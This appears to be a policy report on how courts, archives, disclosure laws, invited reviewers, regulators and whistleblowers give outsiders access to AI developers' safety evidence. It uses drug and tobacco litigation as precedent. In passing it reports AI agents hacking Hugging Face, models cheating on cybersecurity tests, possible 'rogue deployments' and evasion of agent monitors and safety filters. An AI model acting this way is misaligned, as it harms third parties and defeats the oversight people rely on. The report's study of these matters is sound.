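| Prempro, a hormone therapy | Ghostwritten articles promoted unapproved uses and played down the risk of breast cancer |
| Celexa and Lexapro, antidepressants | A ghostwritten report misrepresented a trial in children as positive, as did the company's account to the FDA |
| Pinnacle, a hip implant | The maker ran a trial to promote the implant and misrepresented the results |
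| Vioxx, a painkiller | The maker minimized heart risks, paid for ghostwritten papers and used trials as marketing |

Ghostwriting appears in three of the four rows and marketing disguised as research in two. A doctor who read only the published papers would have had little chance of noticing either. Together, the cases suggest a wider practice in the drug industry, whereas one company's documents might have pointed only to a problem in its marketing department.

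The review didn't systematically compare cases with and without secrecy, so it can't show how common the practice was. People challenge confidentiality when they expect to find something important, so a review of successful challenges leaves out the sealed files that contain nothing of interest. David Egilman also estimated that he had earned more than $5 million as an expert witness over 35 years, so his son wasn't a disinterested observer. The examples are still useful because readers can check many of the underlying documents.

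Litigation can also lead researchers to better data. Outside experts learned of the evidence about Vioxx's dangers only through lawsuits, according to *The Big Data Regulator Rebooted*, an article in the *California Law Review*. Independent researchers later found warning signs in data the FDA already had nearly three and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug.

Egilman and colleagues want judges to require reasons for secrecy and to consider time limits on it. They also want protective orders to let experts and litigants contest confidentiality so they can inform regulators and, where appropriate, the public. Such a clause would have given Egilman much of what he tried to write into his own agreement.

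In a reply to the review, the law professors Nicholas Bagley and Glenn Cohen objected that lawyers might bring fewer cases without the extra money that companies pay for secrecy. They also argued that claimants may wait for someone else to pay for the first lawsuit if everyone can read the documents from it.

Both are plausible, although lawyers in Los Angeles reported no fall in settlements after California restricted secrecy in harassment cases. Judges could reduce the second problem by giving the lawyers who did the original work a share of what later claimants win, as they already do in coordinated proceedings. Bagley and Cohen instead suggest relying less on courts, for example by making companies disclose more and giving regulators more resources.

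### The tobacco and opioid archives

Most researchers will never work on a lawsuit or intervene in one, so they depend on public archives. The largest of these exist because governments demanded documents as well as money when they settled lawsuits with companies.

The model for a public archive of company documents is the tobacco collection at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In the 1990s, cigarette companies released internal documents under several settlements, including the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement with the states, which was worth more than $200 billion. The Disinformation Chronicle puts the release at 43 million pages. Money from the Master Settlement Agreement helped UCSF establish its library of tobacco documents in 2002.

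The archive has been useful for questions outside the original lawsuits. In 2005, for example, a journalist searching it found that a science columnist who had played down the dangers of secondhand smoke was on a tobacco company's payroll.

UCSF and Johns Hopkins University launched a similar archive for opioids, the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, in 2021. Two years earlier, historians had asked the court overseeing the national opioid litigation for full and permanent access to the records because they feared that companies would bargain for secrecy in settlement talks, as Hong explains in *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases*. The archive is now the official public repository under court orders and agreements with state attorneys general, and settlements of states' lawsuits paid part of its costs.

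The archive has grown mostly through large releases:

- The consulting firm McKinsey's $573 million settlement with 47 states, five territories and the District of Columbia led to the release of more than 114,000 documents, according to India Education Diary's *UCSF*.
- The archive added 1.4 million documents from Mallinckrodt, a bankrupt maker of generic opioids, as Kurtzman (2022) reported in *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*.

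It held over 16 million pages by April 2026, according to *Opioid drugs (41) What is the role of the pharmaceutical industry?* (2026), a post on the HIFA health information forum.

A planned release of Purdue Pharma documents will be larger than the entire tobacco collection, 25 years after West Virginia sued the company over OxyContin. Purdue's first bankruptcy plan included a public repository, but the Supreme Court rejected that plan in June 2024. A new plan took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. A 14-member board will oversee the publication of about 100 million pages, including many that the public has never seen, according to Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*.

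#### Searching and redaction

UCSF groups documents into collections, often by company or lawsuit, and describes where each collection came from. According to the UCSF Library, researchers can search the opioid collections together with those on tobacco, drugs, chemicals, food and fossil fuels. Someone studying how companies respond to early signs of danger can compare several industries with one search.

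Someone other than the archive may have redacted the documents it holds. According to its page for a set of 51 hearing transcripts from Purdue's bankruptcy, in *Opioids Collections*, the archive's staff made no redactions. Researchers who find a gap in such a collection have to work out whether a company, a lawyer or a court made it, and why.

#### Research across companies

Research on opioid diversion, the movement of prescription drugs into illegal use, shows why a combined archive helps. Earlier studies mostly looked at users, many of whom said they got the pills from friends or family. Lentacker and colleagues used the archive's documents to examine diversion further up the supply chain. The archive's co-directors discuss the study in *The Opioid Industry Documents Archive* and argue that signs of diversion and oversupply are also visible among wholesalers, pharmacies and rogue prescribers.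 A survey of users couldn't have shown what those businesses knew about suspicious orders.

The documents in the McKinsey release run from 2004 to 2019 and show the firm advising Purdue, Endo, Johnson & Johnson and Mallinckrodt on how to sell more opioids. A researcher with only Purdue's files might have thought Purdue came up with its sales methods alone. AI developers also share contractors, including outside testers, so a contractor's records might show a weakness in several developers' safety tests.

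### Selection, context and hindsight

Documents from lawsuits can mislead researchers because lawyers choose many of them to win a case. Lilly complained that the *Times* had seen "cherry-picked" documents, a "tiny fraction" of the more than 11 million pages the company had produced, according to Psychiatric News' *Lilly to Pay Out Millions to Settle Lawsuits Over Zyprexa*. Weinstein also worried that a document that looks damning by itself can turn out to be neutral or even favorable in context.

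But the company usually has the context and can publish it. The protective order didn't stop Lilly from releasing more of its own documents. Releasing them would have harmed Lilly if they contained trade secrets, but a company that complains about missing context and releases none deserves some skepticism.

Hindsight bias is hard to correct for when researchers see only the documents filed in court. Suppose an AI developer's safety staff send a worried email before each of 50 launches, and one launch ends in disaster. The claimants' lawyers will file the email about that launch. A researcher who reads only the court file is likely to conclude that the staff saw the disaster coming and managers ignored them. All 50 emails would show that the staff worried every time, which made any single warning less informative. Managers might still have been wrong to launch, but the email alone wouldn't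 prove it.

Large archives let researchers count the warnings about harms that never occurred, but small collections don't. UCSF's *Zyprexa Litigation Documents*, for example, began with leaked documents and contains only part of what Eli Lilly produced in litigation. Even a complete production includes only what the claimants requested and the company had kept.

Test results suffer less from these problems than emails do. If a table shows that a chatbot agreed with delusional users in 18% of conversations, the figure means much the same before and after an accident. Researchers would still need to know which version of the model the company tested, how it chose the prompts, and whether it ran other tests that gave different results.

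### An archive for AI cases

UCSF's 2021 list of its collections didn't mention technology companies, although UCSF may have added some since. An archive of AI developers' documents could start with what courts have already made public, such as the unsealed filings and trial exhibits from Musk's case against OpenAI and the released parts of Anthropic's documents in *Bartz*. It could also include the internal research that came out in the social media cases. These documents are public but scattered, and most concern copyright, corporate structure or social media, not the safety testing of AI models.

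The states' lawsuits against OpenAI are probably the best chance of getting safety tests. An attorney general, unlike a family that needs money quickly, can make publication a condition of settlement, as the states did with McKinsey. The agreement could require OpenAI to give its test reports, incident reviews and messages about launch decisions to an archive, and to pay for storing them.

It would also need to specify who removes users' private conversations and working attack prompts, and who checks those redactions. If OpenAI did both, it could hide embarrassing results along with dangerous ones. An independent reviewer could prevent that, but would need the expertise to tell a working attack from an obsolete one.

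Delay may be a bigger problem. The Purdue documents will still help historians and health researchers, because people are still dying from opioids. A safety test of a chatbot that OpenAI retired years ago would be much less useful for protecting current users. States could ask for regular releases while their cases continue, starting with tests of models that people still use.

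## Access without a lawsuit: disclosure laws, invited reviewers and whistleblowers

Some AI developers already have to release safety information regularly, even when no settlement requires it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish some of this information and report more of it to officials. Developers can also invite outside reviewers, government agencies can demand documents, and employees can report what they have seen.

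| Route | Who sees the information | Who chooses it | What they can pass on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication required by law | Everyone | The developer, on topics set by law | All of it |
| Confidential reports required by law | State agencies or the EU's AI Office | The developer, on topics set by law | Reports to other government bodies, and combined figures to the public |
| Audit required by law | An auditor hired by the developer | The auditor, within what the audit reasonably needs | A report that the developer can redact before publishing |
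| Invited review | Reviewers the developer agrees to admit | The developer and the reviewers | Usually a report, on terms they negotiate |
| Government investigation | The agency | The agency, unless a court narrows its demand | Evidence to some other agencies, or to a court if it sues |
| Whistleblowing | Certain officials and managers | The employee | Whatever the officials decide to use |

### What the state laws make public

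The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to companies that train frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California passed the first of these state disclosure laws, *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to register from 2027 and adds requirements for safety frameworks and audits in 2028.

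Each law requires a large developer to publish two kinds of documents:

- a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks
- a transparency report with each new model, which summarizes the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part

A summary can leave out a lot. If a developer ran 40 tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could probably comply by describing the results in a paragraph, without publishing any scores. Illinois at least requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier for researchers to compare developers.

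The developer can also redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions first, whereas a company that wants to seal a court filing has to ask a judge.

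The bigger problem for most people suing over chatbots is the laws' narrow definition of "catastrophic risk". A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A test of whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users falls outside this definition, so the developer doesn't have to publish even a summary of it. The eight killings in Tumbler Ridge would also fall well below the threshold.

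### What goes only to officials

A developer must tell state officials about any "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count only under the deception definition, and even that is debatable.

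| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can change the three-month schedule for reporting on internal use | The developer, if the new schedule is reasonable | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
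| Annual public reports on incidents begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The reports on internal use summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from models a company uses itself, including unreleased ones. Unreleased models can be dangerous too. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model in the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so such a prototype might appear only in the confidential summaries.

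People can normally request a state agency's records, but all three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries. California's legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes that its officials hold. Officials can send incident reports to other parts of government, but the public gets only anonymized, combined information once a year.

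These exemptions cover the government's copies. Nothing in the three laws makes the developer's own copy privileged, so a claimant could still request it in discovery. The laws may even make that easier. A lawyer who reads a notice that a developer removed test results from a transparency report knows what to ask for, and the five-year rule means the unredacted version should still exist. This could help with the Catch-22 Cen and colleagues described, at least for catastrophic risks.

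Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, much as OpenAI does with its source code under the protective order in the authors' case.

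Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version. The audit must say whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get an excellent audit even if its models are unsafe.

If the same firm audited OpenAI and Anthropic, it could read both companies' unredacted documents. The law doesn't forbid this, but each developer can impose confidentiality terms that might stop the firm from comparing the documents.

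### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains the code's rules for these models.

The EU defines a serious incident much more broadly than the American laws do. Its definition includes a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. A chatbot's role in one suicide could therefore be reportable in Europe but not under the three state laws. The code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on severity.

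Most of the information still goes only to officials. Developers who sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years and give it on request to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide on the independent website EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

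The AI Office can demand more documents, test a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. A researcher it appoints could learn a lot but would have to protect trade secrets. The AI Act gives other researchers no right to the documents. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. A similar rule for AI developers would help independent researchers more than anything in the three state laws.

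### Inviting reviewers after an incident

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, and two outside groups published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities and behavior in AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the groups' access.

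Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI said the agents' records were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no evidence to the contrary. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

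The original plan was for only a two-day visit, for which OpenAI chose about 285 of the records by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that behaved differently. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set of records. This was generous, but OpenAI could have refused, and the reviewers could not have asked a judge to order access.

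The two sides agreed on seven questions about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. The agreement left out:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how the behavior arose in training
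- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how well OpenAI had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another

A court would want to know most of these things. METR's report describes in detail what the agents did, but it can't settle California's allegation that OpenAI was careless.

The reviewers disclosed what they couldn't check within that scope. They couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. They had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't rule out that the agents had altered some of the records. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*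 (Greenblatt, 2026). METR didn't catch it lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI let the reviewers describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other nonpublic information. The reviewers' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the rest. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the reviewers' conclusions. Every invited reviewer should include such a statement, so that readers can learn whether the redactions matter without learning what was redacted.

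METR also admitted that it depends on good relationships with AI companies. The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. An expert in a lawsuit faces different pressures because one side is paying, but the expert doesn't need another invitation from the defendant.

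Even so, the public learned much more from this review than it usually does from an expert bound by a protective order. The reviewers also published only four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI, while New York State waited 16 months just for permission to see the documents in *Wilk*.

### Reviewing several developers at once

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR use their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report and told it nonpublic facts, such as how they used the models inside the company, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The Frontier Risk Report came out in May 2026, less than two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

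This is probably the best example so far of independent reviewers combining internal evidence from several AI developers. No court had to change a protective order, and none of the companies had to trust its competitors with its secrets. But each developer had to agree, and one with worse practices could have refused. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis without the same access.

Reviewers of a single developer can negotiate access to nonpublic material. When METR assessed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each place where this evidence influenced its conclusions.

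Such access can also reveal flaws that a developer has missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Government testers in Britain and the United States have found ways around unreleased safety filters that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them.

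Most of this work concerns catastrophic risks, and METR specializes in them. A psychiatrist who wants to compare how developers test their chatbots' responses to suicidal users would need a similar invitation from each developer. Developers facing lawsuits over suicides have a reason not to invite the psychiatrist, because the findings could become evidence.

### What government investigators can demand

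The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can issue a civil investigative demand when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices. This type of subpoena can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The FTC doesn't have to file a lawsuit first, so it can see the evidence before deciding whether it has a case. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and judges generally do so if the information is reasonably relevant to the investigation.

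In 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies hand over similar records, FTC staff can compare them, which claimants in separate lawsuits usually can't do.

Outsiders can't get the documents from the FTC through a freedom of information request, because federal law exempts material that the agency obtains this way. The FTC can share the material with state and federal law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, and Congress can obtain it too. If the FTC sues, it can file documents in court, where the rules on sealing apply. If it settles, it typically publishes its complaint and the agreed order, but not the evidence behind them.

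Claimants can ask the company for copies of whatever it gave the FTC, which should cost little to produce again. But some judges reject a request for everything a company gave an agency and make the claimant explain why each category of documents matters to their own case.

The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, it asked how the companies test for and monitor harm to users, which is close to what families suing over a suicide want to know. The FTC can publish what it learns from these studies, but not trade secrets, and its reports often combine companies' answers so readers can't tell which company gave which answer.

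State attorneys general have their own subpoena powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But California's complaint about OpenAI's response to the state's subpoena suggests that a subpoena doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

### Employees who speak up

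Employees often know which tests a company cut short or which warnings managers ignored, but most have signed non-disclosure agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI then said it wouldn't take the equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

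A subpoena overrides these agreements, so they mainly deter people from talking before a lawsuit, when a lawyer is still working out whether there is a case and what to ask for.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates on their response. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

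The protection is narrow in three ways:

- It covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues, but not to reporters, researchers or claimants' lawyers.
- They need reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation of the transparency law.

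Suppose an OpenAI investigator had wanted to tell the attorney general in 2025 that managers had decided not to warn the police about Van Rootselaar. Even if SB 53 had been in force, it probably wouldn't have protected the investigator, because one threatening user isn't a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might have helped if they had reasonably believed the decision was illegal.

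Illinois protects much the same group of employees. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. California and Illinois both exempt employees' reports from public records requests, so a claimant may never learn that an employee warned the state about the product that harmed them.

Federal law protects AI workers only in certain situations. For example, securities law protects people who report fraud against investors, and trade secret law lets an employee give confidential documents to a government official or their own lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect workers who report serious AI dangers or violations of federal law, and would stop companies from removing that protection by contract. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

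Frances Haugen's leak from Facebook helped claimants far more than a confidential report would have, because anyone could read the documents. SB 53 would not protect an AI employee who gave similar documents to the press today. That limit may be reasonable for a document that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, but it's hard to justify for a test showing that a chatbot encourages suicide.

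### What researchers still lack

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, May 2025) lists four kinds of data that AI companies have and independent researchers don't: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to fine-tune models, and the results of internal evaluations. The paper argues that without these, outsiders can hardly verify companies' claims about safety.

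They also classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. The result fits their argument but doesn't prove it. The companies had the data and still wrote little about these subjects, so better access might not be enough to get the research done.

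Since then, developers have published much more about incidents. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Some of these disclosures are quite damaging. Axios reports that OpenAI found evidence that it had accidentally trained in some of the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack by rewarding it. A lawyer can now ask for the records of that training run, which outsiders might otherwise never have heard of.

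But developers choose which incidents to investigate and how much to say about them. METR's agreement left out how the agents' behavior arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be accurate. However, that ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company can often avoid violating it by saying less.

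Charnock and colleagues suggest what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. They want a general public report and a more detailed confidential one for regulators or trusted reviewers, at least every 90 days. They would start with four subjects:

- which worrying behaviors the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
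- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Most of these could go into a public report without revealing much that would help a competitor. The authors acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check the answers, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since Goodyear's lawyer misled even a judge about its tire tests. A public report is much more useful if someone independent can check it against the company's records.

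The largest remaining gap is evidence about ordinary harm to users, such as tests of how a chatbot responds to delusions or suicidal thoughts. State disclosure laws mostly don't cover it, and invited reviewers rarely study it. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, makes a small start by requiring companies to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Researchers could learn from that figure how often the safeguard worked as designed, but not how often the chatbot failed to refer someone who needed help.

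## Combining evidence on safety testing: the argument and its premises

If a developer released its tests of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, researchers would learn a lot, but they would learn more by comparing those tests with others. Pooling of evidence means combining documents or test results from several cases or developers so that people can analyze them together. It can happen at three levels:

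- Pooling across cases combines documents about one product from several lawsuits. Two families' lawyers could compare what OpenAI gave each of them, for example.
- Pooling across developers combines different companies' documents, such as OpenAI's and Character.AI's launch reviews.
- Merging raw results puts individual test conversations from several sources into one dataset.

The table shows how the main barriers affect each level.

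| Barrier | Across cases | Across developers | Raw results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protective order that limits documents to one case | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Protective order that allows sharing in suits against the same company | Allows it for lawyers | Blocks it | Allows it for that company's tests |
| Sealing | Blocks it for the public | Blocks it for the public | Matters less, because lawyers probably file few complete datasets |
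| Settlement that makes the claimant return documents | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Disclosure law that requires only summaries | Helps a little | Helps a little | Doesn't help |

The case for loosening these rules depends on five premises:

1. The decisive evidence about safety is inside the company.
2. Each outsider sees only a fragment of it.
3. Confidentiality rules, and not cost or lack of interest, keep the fragments apart.
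4. The whole would show what no fragment shows.
5. Narrower measures would protect legitimate secrets.

### Evidence outside the company

Outsiders can sometimes discover a danger without the company's files. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from May 1999 to September 2004. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* looked for its effects on the heart in British health data. A comparison of current and past users showed an 18% higher risk of major cardiovascular events, which became statistically significant three years after launch. A second method, which compared different periods in the same patients' lives, showed an 83% higher risk after two years. The researchers already knew which drug and harm to look for, so someone searching at the time might have taken longer.

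Chatbots are harder to study this way because health records don't usually show who used which chatbot. Developers' logs contain this information, but outsiders rarely get access to them.

Some failures don't show up in the developer's tests. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. The best evidence of such an attack may be on a customer's computers, but it may not exist, since fewer than half of organizations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers' disclosures are limited by what they know, and that they don't understand the risks well enough on their own.

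The premise is therefore strongest for questions about the company's knowledge and about models that outsiders can't use because the developer hasn't released them or has retired them. It is weaker for a chatbot that anyone can test today.

### Who keeps the fragments apart?

Most outsiders see only fragments of the evidence, either what a company published or what one lawsuit produced, and someone with an interest in the result often chose those fragments. METR's reviewers and the FTC are among the exceptions. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, a painkiller similar to Vioxx, in which the published article reported fewer ulcers after six months. The article's authors already had the results for all 12 months, which showed no advantage over the comparison drugs.

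The claim that confidentiality keeps people from combining the fragments of evidence is more doubtful, though it's clearly true of some lawsuits. The lawyers in the Singulair cases had already read the documents they wanted to reuse, so neither cost nor lack of interest was stopping them.

Virginia removed this obstacle for many claimants. *Marked Confidential* (Ribeiro, 2022) notes that under Virginia law, protective orders in injury and wrongful-death suits can't stop lawyers from sharing documents with lawyers in similar cases. Comparing how often lawyers share evidence in Virginia and in neighboring states would test the premise well.

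Federal courts once interpreted the federal rules to require parties to file depositions and some other discovery material, which the public could then read unless a judge ordered otherwise. If few people used those files, lack of interest may matter more than reformers think.

Cost matters much more when researchers want to merge raw results. METR's reviewers used about $400,000 worth of AI models to analyze a single incident. Publishing information doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that publishing a program's code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

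The premise would be more accurate without the words "and not cost or lack of interest". Lifting confidentiality would probably be enough for lawyers suing the same company, but a university researcher would also need money and staff.

### What five reviewers can see together

Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user in one of every 1,000 test conversations. At that rate, a million such conversations would include about 1,000 failures.

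If the trials are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 0.999ⁿ. A reviewer with 500 trials therefore has about a 61% chance of seeing none. Five such reviewers who pool their 2,500 trials have about an 8% chance.

| | 500 trials | 2,500 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of seeing no failures | 61% | 8% |
| Chance of seeing at least two | 9% | 71% |
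| Failure rate that zero failures would rule out with 95% confidence | Above about 1 in 170 | Above about 1 in 830 |

Even if the five never speak to one another, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them sees the chatbot fail. On average, two will see a failure and three won't. The three may tell people that the chatbot passed, while the other two, who have probably seen only one failure each, may dismiss it as a fluke. Pooling their results wouldn't change how often the chatbot fails, but they would know that it had failed more than once and could estimate the rate.

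Vioxx is a real example of what merging can show. A team led by the medical researcher Joseph Ross obtained data from 30 of Merck's trials through litigation and merged the records of 20,152 people who took either Vioxx or a placebo. The team added the trials in the order Merck completed them, to see what an analyst could have known at each date. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* describes the results.

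By December 2000, when Merck had finished 21 of the trials, people on Vioxx had about twice the rate of deaths and cardiovascular events as people on placebo. That estimate was very uncertain, and the data were also consistent with a slightly lower rate on Vioxx. By June 2001 the estimated increase was 35%, at the edge of statistical significance. Merck withdrew the drug more than three years later.

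All six researchers had been paid consultants for people suing Merck. One was David Egilman, who leaked the Zyprexa documents. That matters when weighing their findings, but the method is standard and the amount of data is impressive. Merck could have done the same analysis itself without asking a judge for anything, so secrecy in court wasn't the only problem.

### When merging misleads

Ross's team could merge the trials because they all compared the same drug with a placebo. Safety tests of chatbots often differ more.

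The most obvious problem is that the reviewers may have tested different versions of the model. If only one of the five tested the version that fails, the other 2,000 trials are irrelevant, and the chance of missing the failure goes back up to 61%. Merging the results can also hide a dangerous version. Suppose one version fails once in 100 trials and the other four never fail. The combined rate is one in 500, which makes the bad version look five times safer than it is. Cen and colleagues point out that even nearly identical training procedures can produce different systems, so a new version number isn't the only warning sign.

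If the chatbot fails only when a user describes suicide as part of a story, 2,500 trials without such a prompt won't reveal the failure. Five reviewers who all use the same 500 prompts will also learn much less than the calculation implies, because their trials aren't independent.

Graders may also disagree about what counts as a failure. One might count only replies that encourage suicide, while another also counts replies that don't mention a crisis line. The sum of their counts would have no clear meaning. If every grader misses half of the failures, the chance of finding none in all 2,500 trials rises from 8% to 29%.

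A more basic flaw is that documents from lawsuits aren't a random sample. Suppose lawyers in five cases each receive 2,000 test conversations, two of which are failures, and file only those two. A researcher who combines the court files will find ten failures in ten conversations, when the true rate is one in 1,000. The lawsuits aren't a random sample of harm either. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, notes that very few injured people sue and that both sides tend to exaggerate. She still thinks lawsuits are useful to organizations because they can reveal problems that employees never reported.

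Pooled court documents can show that a type of failure exists or that a company knew about it. To estimate how often the failure happens, researchers need complete test results, including the trials in which nothing went wrong.

### Trade secrets, privacy and attackers

A count of failures on a safety test usually reveals little about how a developer trains its models. The test prompts are more sensitive because a good set is expensive to build, and a competitor that gets it could train its own model to pass the test without making the model safer.

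Pooling can weaken users' privacy even if each company removes their names. One file might contain a user's age and town, and another that user's diagnosis and occupation. Someone with both files may be able to identify the user. This is a good reason to keep real users' conversations out of most pooled datasets, but it hardly applies to tests in which an employee or another AI plays the user.

The risk from attackers is harder to dismiss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out abilities that are more dangerous could be too sensitive to share. A combined set of attack prompts from several developers would be more useful to a criminal than any one developer's set.

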